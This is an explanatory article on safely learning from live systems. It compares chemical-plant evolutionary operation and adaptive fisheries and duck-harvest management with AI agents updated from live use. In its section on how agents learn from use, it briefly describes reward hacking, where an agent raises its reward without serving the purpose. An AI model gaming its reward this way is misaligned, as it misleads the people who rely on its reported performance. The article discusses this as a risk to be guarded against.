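# Safe learning from live deployment: what industrial process experiments and adaptive ecosystem management offer AI agents that learn in use

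## Learning from a system while it is in use

Operators can improve some systems, such as chemical plants, dammed rivers, hunted duck populations and large websites, only by changing them while they run. Nobody has a faithful copy to practise on, and the people who depend on the output cannot go without it during an experiment. In a running-process experiment, the operator makes a planned change to such a system and measures the effect while still delivering the normal output. Industrial statisticians have worked this way since the 1950s, and fisheries and wildlife managers since the 1970s. Both groups have used written safeguards, and some of their failures are well documented.

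AI agents are a recent example of a system that developers learn from while it is in use. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing code or changing an airline booking. Developers used to train a model, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Some now use online learning, which means updating a deployed system from the outcomes of its use while it keeps running. Each update changes a running system, so it raises questions that plant operators and river managers have been answering for decades, with mixed success.

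### Why laboratory results and simulations fall short

Manufacturers usually find the settings for a process in a laboratory, on a small pilot plant or in a computer model, then transfer them to full-size equipment, where they are seldom quite right. Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, attributes this partly to scale, because the relation between settings and output shifts and distorts between laboratory and plant. The best temperature for a flask, for example, need not be the best for a reactor. The best settings also change over time as equipment warms up, machines wear, sensors drift and raw materials vary from batch to batch. A computer model never captures all the variability of the physical process.

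People are harder to simulate than reactors. Developers often test customer-service agents on customers played by a second LLM. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice by having 451 people play the customers instead, with the same agent and the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were too easy to serve because they volunteered order numbers and email addresses at once, stayed polite and seldom pushed back when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, a widely used model, were short, compared with 29% of the messages from people. The human participants were also playing a role, so the gap between simulated customers and real ones may be even larger.

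A developer also can't correct a simulated score just by subtracting a few points. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Switching the LLM that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

No advance test can also include the changes that the release itself causes. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that changes what its users like by repeatedly suggesting certain content. In ride-hailing, each match between a driver and a passenger moves the driver, which changes the matches available afterwards.

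### Information against risk

Offline tests are still useful for finding the right region of settings. The operator then starts from a reference condition, the best settings known so far, to which the system can return. The operator tries perturbations around it, which are deliberate changes to a setting to learn its effect. It is hard to decide how large these changes should be.

Suppose the yield of a plant varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, for reasons nobody controls, and one extra degree of heat raises the average yield by half a point. The operator runs *n* batches at the old temperature and *n* at the new one and compares the averages. The difference has a standard error of √(2/*n*) points. For the half-point effect to be three standard errors from zero, *n* must be 72. With two extra degrees, if the effect doubles, 18 batches at each setting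 are enough. In general, the number needed at each setting is 18σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the size of the effect. If doubling the perturbation doubles the effect, it cuts the time to a quarter, but it also takes the plant further from the conditions known to be safe.

For full-scale production, Rutten recommends many small steps, since large ones carry a high risk of unsaleable product. Small steps take longer, and they may lead the plant to stop at a local optimum, which is better than nearby settings but worse than another one further off. Control engineers have run into the same difficulty. A "plant-friendly" experiment respects the operator's limits on its duration, on the swings in input and output, and on the size of each move. Narasimhan and Rengaswamy's *Multi-objective optimal input design for plant friendly identification* reports that those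 limits have turned out to be "in direct conflict" with what a good measurement requires.

The control theorist Feldbaum generalised the problem as dual control, in which a controller must both steer an uncertain process towards a goal and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. A mathematical method called dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance, but the calculation is generally intractable, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains. Adaptive management applies a rougher version of the same idea to natural resources, making policy decisions that also test competing explanations of how a resource behaves. It is active when managers choose actions partly to learn from them, and passive when they choose actions for the expected result and learning is a by-product.

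Since nobody can compute the ideal balance, operators rely on safeguards. A guardrail metric is a quantity that must not get worse during the experiment, whatever happens to the quantity they hope to improve. A stopping rule, set in advance, specifies when the experiment ends or the system returns to its reference condition. Rollback means restoring an earlier version or setting after a change proves harmful.

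Running a system without experimenting on it also has a downside. In 1957 the statistician George Box introduced evolutionary operation (EVOP), which improves a production process through small planned changes repeated during normal production. He thought it was nearly always inefficient to run a plant for product alone, and that it should yield "product plus information on how to improve the product" (quoted in Rutten).

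### Watching, adjusting and experimenting

An operator can watch a system, adjust it after each result, or change it according to a plan. These approaches support very different conclusions, though people often call all three learning from experience.

Records gathered by only watching a system can mislead about causes. Suppose that plant workers turn up the heat whenever the raw material arrives damp, and that damp material gives a poor yield. The logbook will then show low yields on hot runs even if the heat helped every time. Box called such records happenstance data. He warned in *Quality Quandaries* (1996) that a statistical model fitted to them may predict well and still be "totally misleading" about causes.

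Adjusting after each result can make matters worse, even though it seems responsible. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming showed this with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through it at a target on a sheet of paper, and each marble rolls a little way off at random. If the funnel stays fixed above the target, the marbles form a stable cluster. *Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, reports that if the experimenter moves the funnel after every drop by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction, the cluster remains stable but its variance doubles. Deming called well-meant adjustments that make things worse "tampering", according to the Deming Institute.

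For example, suppose a machine fills bags, and each bag comes out 1 gram too heavy or 1 gram too light, with equal chance and independently of the bag before. One operator leaves the machine alone, while another corrects it after every bag by the full amount of the last error.

| Bag | Error with the machine left alone (g) | Correction in force (g) | Error with full compensation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
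| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

After the first bag, each weight contains its own random error minus the previous bag's error. The variances of independent errors add, so if each error has variance σ², the weight has variance 2σ². In the long run, a quarter of the second operator's bags are 2 grams light, a quarter are 2 grams heavy and half are exact. The variance is 2 instead of 1, and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 41% larger.

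This lesson has a limit that quality trainers tend to pass over. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) objected that the funnel's conditions are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control to a target has worked very well for decades. The doubling of variance depends on independent errors. If a disturbance persists, so that successive errors have a correlation of ρ, full compensation leaves a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is an improvement once ρ exceeds one half. Smaller corrections also do less damage. When errors are independent, removing only a tenth of each one raises the variance by about 5%. An operator therefore needs to know whether the last bad result was chance or the start of a trend, and a single result is not enough to tell.

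A planned experiment can separate the effect of a setting from the effect of damp material. The operator picks two settings in advance, assigns them to batches by coin toss, keeps to the plan regardless of early results, and compares the averages at the end. Both settings then get damp material about equally often, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the setting.

### How an agent learns from use

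A coding assistant that suggests the next line of a program can learn from whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions. The developer's software turns each outcome into a reward, a number that training is meant to increase, such as 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for an ignored one. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that suggestions that received more than the average reward become more likely in similar situations and the others less likely. The developer saves the new weights as a checkpoint, a version of the model that can be put into service now or brought back later. Once users have the new checkpoint, their reactions to it supply the rewards for the next round of training.

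Behdin and colleagues report that at Cursor, which makes a code editor, one round of learning from live use takes 1.5 to 2 hours for the code-completion model. The rounds are short because policy gradients, a common family of training methods, require actions produced by the current weights for an accurate update. Once the weights change, earlier interactions are out of date, and the developer needs new ones from live users.

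This loop does not fit neatly under watching, adjusting or experimenting. An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so similar requests draw different replies, and those differences act as small perturbations whose rewards the algorithm can compare. This gives better evidence than a logbook. But every batch of rewards also contains luck, and an update that follows the batch too closely follows the luck as well, much like the operator with the bags. Large batches and small steps limit this. The loop does not compare the new checkpoint with the old one under the same conditions, so someone has to run a separate experiment to do that. The ride-hailing company Lyft ran one when it deployed a driver-matching system that updates itself. Before the global rollout, its engineers switched back and forth between policies on the live service and measured the difference. Even so, they wrote that "trusting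 an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", a line that Behdin and colleagues quote.

The reward is another source of trouble. An accepted suggestion is a proxy outcome, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for the result people care about, in this case a working program. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. Even without reward hacking, the proxy can differ greatly from the result people want. In the customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, an automatic check gave the agent a reward of 1 if the database ended up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful, and 33% of the full-reward ones failures or only partial successes. Some of that disagreement may be the customers' mistake, since a person can be happy with a refund that broke company policy, and the benchmark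 has known faults of its own. Still, an agent learning from that reward would often learn from scores its customers would dispute.

### What changes, and how often

A developer can also let an agent learn without changing its weights. The updates can go into the prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each task), a memory of notes from earlier tasks, or an external filter (a separate program that checks the agent's actions and blocks some of them). *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts self-changing agents by whether the model, the memory, the tools or the workflow evolves. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights kept a memory of verdicts and corrections from its own use. With the LLM Mistral Large, it reached 2.6 times the success rate of a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection.

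The difference matters for safety because anyone can read a note or an instruction, compare it with last week's and delete it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that finding out why two model checkpoints behave differently can take additional controlled experiments. The word "frozen" can mislead, however, because the classification in *ENGRAM* (2026) counts only changes to the LLM that does the acting. An agent may have frozen weights in this sense while a second model that manages its memory continues to train.

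Systems also differ in how often they are updated. Under periodic retraining, a developer collects feedback for weeks or months, then trains, tests and releases a new checkpoint. Performance slips as the world changes, until the next release restores it. Behdin and colleagues draw this pattern as a sawtooth and argue that a deployed agent should never stop learning if it still receives a usable reward and its world is too complex for it to master. To the objection that developers can test a fixed model exhaustively before release, they reply that fixed models also become unsafe as conditions change. That is a fair argument against leaving a model unchanged for years, but a weaker one against monthly retraining with a test before each release. It also leaves open how to test a model that will change within hours. Their practical advice conflicts on this point. They want fallback policies ready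 in case the learner misbehaves, but they also want developers to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than fixed, and developers can't roll back without a fixed version.

The older live experiments have track records, so we can examine what made each one safe. The perturbation may have been small, or the damage may have been visible before it could spread. Operators may have been able to return the system to its reference condition, or someone outside the experiment may have had the power to end it. AI developers can then ask whether the same safeguard would work for an agent that learns.

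## Evolutionary operation in chemical plants

Evolutionary operation (EVOP) perturbs a running process so slightly that every batch should still be good enough to sell. Box (1957) proposed the method in *Evolutionary Operation* and meant it for the people who already ran the process, because technical staff were scarce. The name comes from an analogy with natural selection, in which the perturbations correspond to variation among offspring and the plant keeps the variants that do well.

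### Cycles and error limits

A team starts by choosing two or three settings that it thinks are important and can change easily. Bender, Douglass and Kramer's *Evolutionary Operations* advises keeping to one or two, while Smart's *Using the Evolutionary Operation Method to Optimize Gas Absorber Operation* puts the practical limit at three. For each setting, the team picks a low and a high level on either side of the reference condition. Two settings give four combinations of low and high, which form the corners of a square with the reference condition at its centre. Three settings give eight combinations, which form the corners of a cube. Statisticians call both arrangements two-level factorial designs.

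The plant makes a batch at each corner and usually one at the centre. One pass through all the combinations is a cycle. The team repeats the cycle at the same settings and keeps a running average for each combination. All the cycles around one reference condition make up a phase.

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 120 °C with a 30% solution, and the team tries 2 degrees and 1 percentage point either way. After four cycles the averages might look like this:

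| Temperature (°C) | Concentration (%) | Average yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 29 | 70.6 |
| 122 | 29 | 72.4 |
| 118 | 31 | 70.9 |
| 122 | 31 | 72.9 |
| 120 | 30 | 71.3 |

The effect of temperature is the average of the two hot corners minus the average of the two cool ones:

(72.4 + 72.9)/2 − (70.6 + 70.9)/2 = 1.9 points

The same calculation for concentration gives 0.4 points. Every corner batch counts towards both effects, so the team can study two settings with the number of batches it would need for one. It can also compare the diagonals of the square, which shows whether the effect of temperature depends on the concentration. Here this interaction is only 0.1 points.

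To judge whether 1.9 points could be luck, the team needs the standard error of an effect. If single batches vary with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* batches has variance σ²/*n*. An effect is half the sum of two such averages minus half the sum of the other two, so its variance is 4 × ¼ × σ²/*n* = σ²/*n* and its standard error is σ/√*n*. With three settings, each effect compares four corners with the other four, so the standard error is σ/√(2*n*).

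EVOP teams traditionally report each effect with limits of ±2 standard errors, or roughly 95% confidence. If σ is 1 point, four cycles give limits of ±1. The temperature effect lies between 0.9 and 2.9, so it is probably real. The concentration effect lies between −0.6 and 1.4 and could easily be zero. After the first cycle the limits would have been ±2, too wide to distinguish even the temperature effect from zero. The first cycle also can't be used to estimate how much repeated batches vary, so Bender and colleagues begin with a value of σ from earlier work.

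If the centre point, which is the reference condition, gives clearly better results than the average of the corners, and neither setting has an effect, the plant is probably already at a peak. In the example, the corners average 71.7, slightly above the centre, a difference well within the noise.

Statisticians would also shuffle the order of the batches within each cycle, for the same reason they assign settings by coin toss. Smart admits that this is difficult in a working plant and suggests using a different sequence in each cycle.

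His own example is a student exercise on a gas scrubber, a column in which a liquid washes carbon dioxide out of a gas stream. In the first phase, the students varied the liquid's flow, its caustic content and the column's packing material. Raising the caustic content from 0% to 1% clearly lowered emissions, but raising the flow from 2.5 to 4.5 litres a minute made no detectable difference. Smart had not expected that, and concluded that the speed of the chemical reaction was limiting the scrubber, rather than the rate at which gas diffused into the liquid. To save time, the students took four samples in a row at each combination instead of completing four separate cycles. Such samples share the same drift, so the calculated error limits can be too narrow.

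Bender and colleagues recommend summarising the results on a prominent information board in the plant, so that anyone interested can follow the experiment. For example, an operator who knows a valve stuck on Tuesday can then object to that day's figures before anyone acts on them.

### The committee

Rutten sets out the team's choices at the end of a phase. If an effect is clear, the team can make the best corner the new reference condition, or take a few more steps in the promising direction and begin the next phase at the best point it finds. In the example, the reactor might move to 122 °C, with 120 and 124 as the next pair of temperatures. If no effect is clear, the team can run more cycles, set the levels further apart or replace one of the settings with another. It may also conclude that no further improvement is possible and stop.

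Box gave no formula for choosing among these and left the decision to a committee of plant staff, management and a statistician. Torczon and Trosset write in *From Evolutionary Operation to Parallel Direct Search* that he kept the rules vague on purpose. A committee can consider things the yield figures leave out, such as a customer's specification, the price of steam or an engineer's suspicion that a pump will not withstand the new setting. Requiring its decision also means that no result, however significant, changes the plant's settings until someone who knows the plant has agreed.

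The vagueness makes false alarms more likely. If a committee meets after every cycle and acts as soon as an effect clears its limits, limits with a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single check have about a 14% chance over five successive checks. In EVOP such a mistake usually does little harm, because the move is small and the next phase may reverse it. Teams have had little guidance on when to decide. In every published application that Rutten found, the experimenters chose for themselves how many cycles to run and how to move afterwards.

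More than thirty years passed before Banerjee and Bhattacharyya wrote down formal rules for which direction to move. Under their rules, the plant should raise a setting if doing so clearly raises the yield, and lower the setting if raising it clearly lowers the yield. If no setting has a clear effect but the centre is clearly better than the corners, the plant has reached its maximum. If nothing is clear, the team should look elsewhere. Rutten points out that these rules still don't specify how far to move.

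Automation made the gap more pressing. *Identifying need for new factors in EVOP* describes teams that met daily or weekly to decide on changes of phase. When Holmes and Holmes developed an automated version in 2002, something had to replace those meetings. The article covers one part of the committee's job, which is noticing that the experiment has been varying the wrong settings. The method estimates the variance of the output in two ways. One is the ordinary variance:

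s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (*n* − 1)

The other uses only the differences between successive readings:

q² = Σ(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² / (2(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of readings. If the readings scatter randomly around a steady average, the two estimates should be about equal. A slow drift inflates s² but hardly affects q². For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, s² is 3.5 and q² is 0.5. A large gap between the two suggests that something outside the experiment is moving the output.

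Rutten recounts how Holmes and Mergen used this comparison in a pet food factory, where an automated EVOP was adjusting two baking temperatures to control pellet moisture. After 18 hours the test showed an instability. The investigators switched to adjusting the moisture of the pellets entering the oven and their rate of flow through it, and the product returned to its target. The likely cause was a rainstorm that had raised the humidity. The calculation detected the change, but people still had to find the cause and choose the new settings.

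### The price of caution

The length of a phase depends on how sure the team wants to be of noticing a real effect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ, a probability that statisticians call the power of the experiment. To clear the limits, the estimate must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to do so, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. Setting Δ equal to 2.8σ/√*n* and solving for the number of cycles gives

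*n* ≈ 7.84σ²/Δ²

The table applies this to a two-setting design with a centre point, which needs five batches per cycle. Each batch takes eight hours.

| Size of the effect | Cycles | Batches | Days of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 8 | 40 | 13 |
| σ/2 | 32 | 160 | 53 |
| σ/4 | 126 | 630 | 210 |

Rutten, drawing on the industrial statistician C. W. Lowe, reports that supervisors usually require experiments to use the smallest change they can measure. If halving the step halves the effect, a supervisor who insists on moving the temperature by 1 degree instead of 2 may turn a two-month phase into a seven-month one. By then the process may have drifted so far that the result no longer applies.

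The 80% standard is arguably too strict for this kind of work. A missed effect is lost in a one-off experiment, but an EVOP team can still find it in the next phase. With an effect of half a standard deviation and only five cycles, the estimate will exceed its limits just 20% of the time but will have the right sign 87% of the time. Box and Draper argued in 1968 that even a few cycles can produce a surprising amount of improvement.

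Rutten's simulations partly support them. He varied the power and measured the total effort needed to reach the best settings of a simple linear process. The best power rose with the number of settings, but with many settings the exact power made little difference. He recommends low power for processes that drift or produce measurements slowly, and higher power for stable processes with frequent measurements. A plant that uses low power will make more wrong moves, so its operators need to be sure that a wrong move does little harm.

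Adding settings makes each cycle longer. A full two-level design for *k* settings takes 2ᵏ batches per cycle, so six settings take 64 batches and ten take 1,024. Every batch contributes to the estimate of every effect, so 64 batches measure six effects as precisely as they would measure two. But the committee has no complete results to review until the cycle ends, and the process has to stay reasonably steady until then.

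Fractional factorial designs shorten the cycle by running only some of the corners. With three settings, running half the corners of the cube takes four batches instead of eight, but the data can't separate the effect of each setting from the interaction between the other two. Rutten found in simulation that such smaller designs greatly reduced the number of measurements needed to reach the optimum. He also cites a warning by Mathur and colleagues that these designs make a move in the wrong direction more likely when the true response is curved.

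### The simplex variant

In 1962 Spendley, Hext and Himsworth replaced the square or cube with a simplex, the figure with the fewest corners that can still show which direction improves the result. For *k* settings it has *k* + 1 corners, so it is a triangle for two settings and a tetrahedron for three. Torczon and Trosset explain that the aim was to complete each new design as quickly as possible. The new procedure also replaced the committee's judgement with a fixed rule, which made it automatic.

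The plant runs one batch at each corner, discards the worst corner and reflects it through the middle of the others. If **w** is the worst point, the new point is

**r** = (2/*k*) × (sum of the other points) − **w**

Suppose the reactor gives yields of 71% at 120 °C and 30% concentration, 73% at 122 °C and 30%, and 72% at 120 °C and 31%. The first point has the lowest yield, so the rule replaces it. With two settings the factor 2/*k* is 1, so the new temperature is 122 + 120 − 120 = 122 °C and the new concentration is 30 + 31 − 30 = 31%. The plant runs a batch there, and the new point forms a triangle with the two remaining points. If the new point is the worst of the three, reflecting it would lead back to the discarded point, so the rule drops the second-worst instead.

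After the first triangle, every batch produces a move, so one bad reading can send the plant the wrong way. A reading that is good only by chance may do more harm, because the search then circles a point that is not really good. A common version of the rule therefore requires a fresh measurement of any point that has survived *k* + 1 successive simplexes.

The later Nelder–Mead method, which became much better known, stretches the simplex when the search is going well and shrinks it when it is not. That helps on a computer, but Rutten considers the method unsuitable for a full-scale plant. Stretching the simplex may take the process into conditions that spoil the product, and shrinking it may make the differences between corners too small to distinguish from noise.

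*Comparison of On-line Design of Experiments Methods on Physical Models* (Rutten, De Ketelaere and De Baerdemaeker, 2011) compared a simplex search with a version of EVOP on a simulated process whose output was profit. The searches started from 25 points when two settings could vary and from 125 when three could. Each search was repeated 30 times, and the study used five noise levels, from none to as much noise as signal. With two settings, simplex often did better when there was little noise, but EVOP's relative performance improved as noise increased. Repeating measurements improved EVOP's typical result but often made its results more variable. With three settings, the results were less clear and depended heavily on the starting point.

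Based on later simulations reported in his thesis, Rutten more firmly prefers simplex for processes with little or no noise, and EVOP for those with a lot of noise or more than three settings. Neither method repeated measurements in that comparison, so EVOP's advantage came from averaging over the corners of its design.

Noise here is relative to the effect of the step, so keeping perturbations tiny creates the conditions in which simplex does worst, even if a plant's equipment is very consistent. Yet some plants adopted simplex. Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, wrote that it was the only modification of Box's method to have seen much use. He knew of no applications of two others, Rotating Square and Random EVOP, which he had described ten years earlier.

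### Why so few plants used it

The early reports were encouraging. In 1966 Hunter and Kittrell reviewed many industrial applications of EVOP and simplex, and Rutten describes the companies' results as very profitable. Bacon (1967), of Du Pont of Canada, wrote in *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants* that various manufacturers had adopted EVOP successfully because it was simple and cheap. But according to Rutten, Bacon also reported that large uncontrolled variations in the feed had caused difficulties in ore processing.

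Hahn and Dershowitz (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation To‐Day*, surveyed people about their experience with the method and found that companies used it much less than the respondents thought they should. The most common reason was reluctance to disturb a manufacturing process. Hahn and Dershowitz thought the remedy was active support from management.

Lowe explained that supervisors would not accept a statistical test when they judged, by eye and from experience, that two numbers were effectively the same. They also refused any experiment that might produce substandard material or raise costs. This is understandable, because a supervisor has to answer for a bad batch this week, while a gain of half a percentage point, if it ever comes, appears in someone else's annual figures.

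Rutten adds three faults in the method itself. EVOP has no clear rule for when to give up on a setting or end the programme. The number of runs doubles with each extra setting. Whether a team finds an effect also depends on how far apart it sets the levels, so levels set cautiously close together can hide the effect of a useful setting. The first fault seems the most damaging in a factory, because the team can't give a manager a definite answer about how long the experiment will take. Rutten also suggests that interest moved in the 1970s to models built from physical laws.

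Little has been published on EVOP since then. Rutten searched a large research database for publications from 2000 to 2014 and found about 100 on EVOP, compared with more than 37,000 on response surface methodology, the family of mostly offline methods from which Box had developed it. Many of the EVOP applications he lists are laboratory fermentations, where there is no saleable output to protect. Factories may use the method without publishing anything, so the count is a better measure of research activity than of industrial use. But Torbeck (2012), in *Tools in Waiting*, gave a similar account of pharmaceutical manufacturing, where managers who had spent years getting a process to work, even poorly, were not going to let floor operators experiment with it. He hoped that changes in drug regulation might create an opportunity for EVOP.

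Some of the plants that did try it made large gains. Rutten describes an enzyme manufacturer where Kvist and Thyregod varied acidity, temperature and nutrient dose and raised the yield by 45%. They divided the trials into two blocks so that conditions had to stay stable for only four or five batches at a time. Hunter and Chacko increased throughput by about 25% in a chemical plant making polymer latex. Hulthén and Evertsson used an automated version to adjust the speed of a rock crusher as its parts wore down, and estimated a gain of 5% to 20% over a fixed speed. People chose to publish these successes, so they don't show what a typical plant could expect. Still, gains this large suggest that some accepted processes were running far from their best settings.

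### Conditions for small steps to be safe

Rutten's conditions for using EVOP include that the process makes a lot of product, settles quickly after a change and gives a quick, measurable result. Smart's scrubber settled slowly. In one test, its outgoing gas contained 5.0% carbon dioxide for about the first eight minutes and then climbed, reaching a steady 8.8% after 44 minutes. A team that took its readings too early would have been comparing temporary states, and running more cycles would only have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

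Speed also determines which changes EVOP can follow. The crusher's parts wear slowly, so the program could keep up with the wear, but Hulthén and Evertsson reported that it could not deal with short-term changes in the rock. Similarly, a plant that needs 53 days for a phase can track a catalyst that ages over several years, but not raw material that varies from one delivery to the next.

Even in a suitable process, a team can get stuck at a local optimum. Rutten and colleagues seemed to find one in the 2011 simulations, at about 30% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. An EVOP team there would see every small change make things worse and might reasonably decide it had finished. Box's committee could set the levels further apart, but moving to a better optimum would mean making worse product for a while, which the method is designed to avoid.

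The most important condition is that the plant can quickly tell acceptable product from unacceptable product. Smart specifies that EVOP is for a process that already makes acceptable product. A small change in a setting usually changes the product only slightly, but someone still has to check. If a laboratory can test a batch within hours, the plant can return to its reference condition after losing one batch at most. But suppose the new temperature leaves a trace impurity that makes a plastic brittle after a year in sunlight. Every batch passes its test, the board shows a rising yield, and the committee moves the reference condition three or four times before the first complaint arrives. By then the plant has sold a year's output, and going back to the old temperature protects only future batches.

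## Adaptive management of fisheries and duck hunting

Chemists can often test a batch within hours of changing the settings, but salmon managers wait about four years for the offspring of this year's spawners to return, and they can't repeat the trial on the same river under the same conditions. Ecologists and fisheries scientists developed adaptive management for slow systems like this, where ordinary research had failed to show what a policy would do. The ecologist C. S. Holling set out the approach in a 1978 book, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed its theory in a 1986 book.

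*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) describes adaptive management as two steps. First, scientists, managers and other interested people combine what they know in a simulation model. Building it helps them agree on the problem, discard policies that could do little good and find the gaps in their knowledge. The gaps usually concern processes that are hard to study on a small scale, such as how survival changes when a population shrinks. The second step is a large experiment with the policy itself, designed to fill those gaps.

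### Passive and active harvest decisions

Suppose 6 million adult salmon return to a river in each generation. The managers let 2 million spawn, and the fleet catches the other 4 million. The spawning grounds may already be full, in which case extra spawners would not produce more fish. Or heavy fishing may have left far fewer fish than the grounds could support.

| Fish left to spawn | Adults returning if the grounds are full | Adults returning if there is room |
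|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| 4 million | 6 million | 12 million |

At the present level both explanations predict the same return, so the managers could keep records for fifty years without learning which is right.

Passive managers choose the catch with the best expected result. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the river has room for more spawners. Leaving 4 million spawners in every generation would allow a catch of 2 million if the grounds are full and 8 million if they are not, which gives an expected catch of 3.2 million. That is less than the present 4 million, so they keep the catch at 4 million. Six million fish return again, the probability stays at 20%, and the managers make the same decision next time.

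Active managers also consider the value of what a test could teach them. They could leave 4 million spawners for one generation, which would reduce the catch by 2 million fish. If the spawning grounds turn out to be full, they go back to the old catch. If not, the catch rises by 4 million in every later generation. With a 20% chance of that increase, the expected gain is 0.8 million fish per generation, which makes up for the lost catch within three generations. In a real river, the ocean also affects how many fish return, so the managers would have to repeat the test and give up more catch.

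Managers can still learn from passive management when weather or politics happens to push the system into new conditions. A US duck hunting programme has relied mostly on this kind of learning for three decades.

### The duck season

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service decides each year how much duck hunting to allow, and the states set their seasons within its limits. Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting reduces duck numbers or mostly kills birds that would have died anyway. In 1995 the agency adopted adaptive harvest management, which lets it set those limits before the question is settled.

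The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) lists the programme's four parts: a short list of regulations to choose from, a set of population models, a weight for each model and a stated objective. For mallards, the objective is the largest total harvest over the long term, which requires a viable population. Each year a computer program finds the regulation with the best expected harvest, given the number of ducks, the condition of their habitat and the current weights. Each model then predicts the next breeding population. When the survey results arrive, the agency raises the weights of the models that predicted the population closely and lowers the weights of the others.

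Mid-continent mallards, which breed from the Canadian prairies to the Great Lakes, are the most important stock. The agency divides the country into four regions along migration routes, and the number of these mallards determines the season in two of them, the Mississippi and Central Flyways.

The menu began with liberal, moderate and restrictive options, each modelled on regulations from a different part of the period 1979 to 1993. Each option sets the length of the season and the number of ducks a hunter may take per day. The agency can't set the number of ducks killed, which also depends on the weather, the timing of migration and how much people hunt. The agency added a very restrictive option in 1997 and dropped it in 2003, partly because it expected that option and the restrictive one to produce about the same harvest.

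The agency can also close the season, but in 2003 the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, asked it not to do so while the mallard population was at or above 5.5 million, and it agreed. Five years later the agency stopped counting Alaskan mallards in this stock and needed a new threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but in simulations that threshold led to 70% more closed seasons. The agency chose 4.75 million, which reproduced the performance of the old rule.

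### Four models of a mallard population

The original models combined two views of death with two views of birth. If hunting deaths are additive, they come on top of natural deaths, and the fraction of birds surviving the year is

S = s₀(1 − K)

where s₀ is survival without hunting and K is the share that hunters kill. If hunting deaths are compensatory, fewer birds die of other causes when hunters take more, so survival stays at s₀ until K exceeds 1 − s₀. On the side of births, reproduction falls either strongly or weakly as the population grows. Biologists call this strong or weak density dependence.

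In its report for the 2022 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service put s₀ for males at 0.79 in the additive models and 0.65 in the compensatory ones. Those values give the following survival rates.

| Share of males that hunters kill | Survival if additive | Survival if compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 65% |
| 14% | 68% | 65% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% |

The agency expects hunters to bag about 11% of adult males in a liberal season, or nearly 14% counting wounded birds they never retrieve. At that rate the two hypotheses' predictions differ by only 3 percentage points. They differ by 14 points when nobody hunts, but the agency says that is outside its experience. An active programme might close the season for a few years to learn which hypothesis is right. The agency instead chooses the regulation it expects to be best for the harvest, so its programme is largely passive.

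### Updating the weights

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to what the survey found, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

new wᵢ = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄)

Here wᵢ is the old weight of model *i* and Lᵢ is the likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicted the result. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every model, we can use

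Lᵢ = exp(−(N − Nᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where N is the population in the survey and Nᵢ is the model's prediction. Suppose all four models start at 25%, σ is 1 million and the survey finds 9.0 million mallards.

| Model | Prediction (millions) | Likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, weak density dependence | 8.6 | 0.923 | 38.2% |
| Compensatory, weak density dependence | 8.2 | 0.726 | 30.1% |
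| Additive, strong density dependence | 7.8 | 0.487 | 20.2% |
| Compensatory, strong density dependence | 7.4 | 0.278 | 11.5% |

After one survey, the additive models together have 58% of the weight, and the models with weak density dependence have 68%. The next update starts from these weights.

All four predictions in the example are too low. The weights still have to add up to 100%, so the least inaccurate model gains as much weight as if it had been right. Something similar happened in 1999, when the population rose from 9.9 million to 11.1 million and all four real models predicted too small a change. The Fish and Wildlife Service took this as a possible sign that every model lacked some important factor. Someone has to look at the size of the errors as well as the weights to notice such a problem.

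### How the weights and models changed

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave the four models equal weight in 1995, and the weights changed little until the surprise of 1999. In 2002 the agency revised the models extensively. Its report for that season describes a correction for models that had overestimated the growth of the mid-continent duck population by 11%. The correction improved the forecasts, but nobody knew what had caused the bias. The agency also changed the updating procedure to include sources of error that the models left out.

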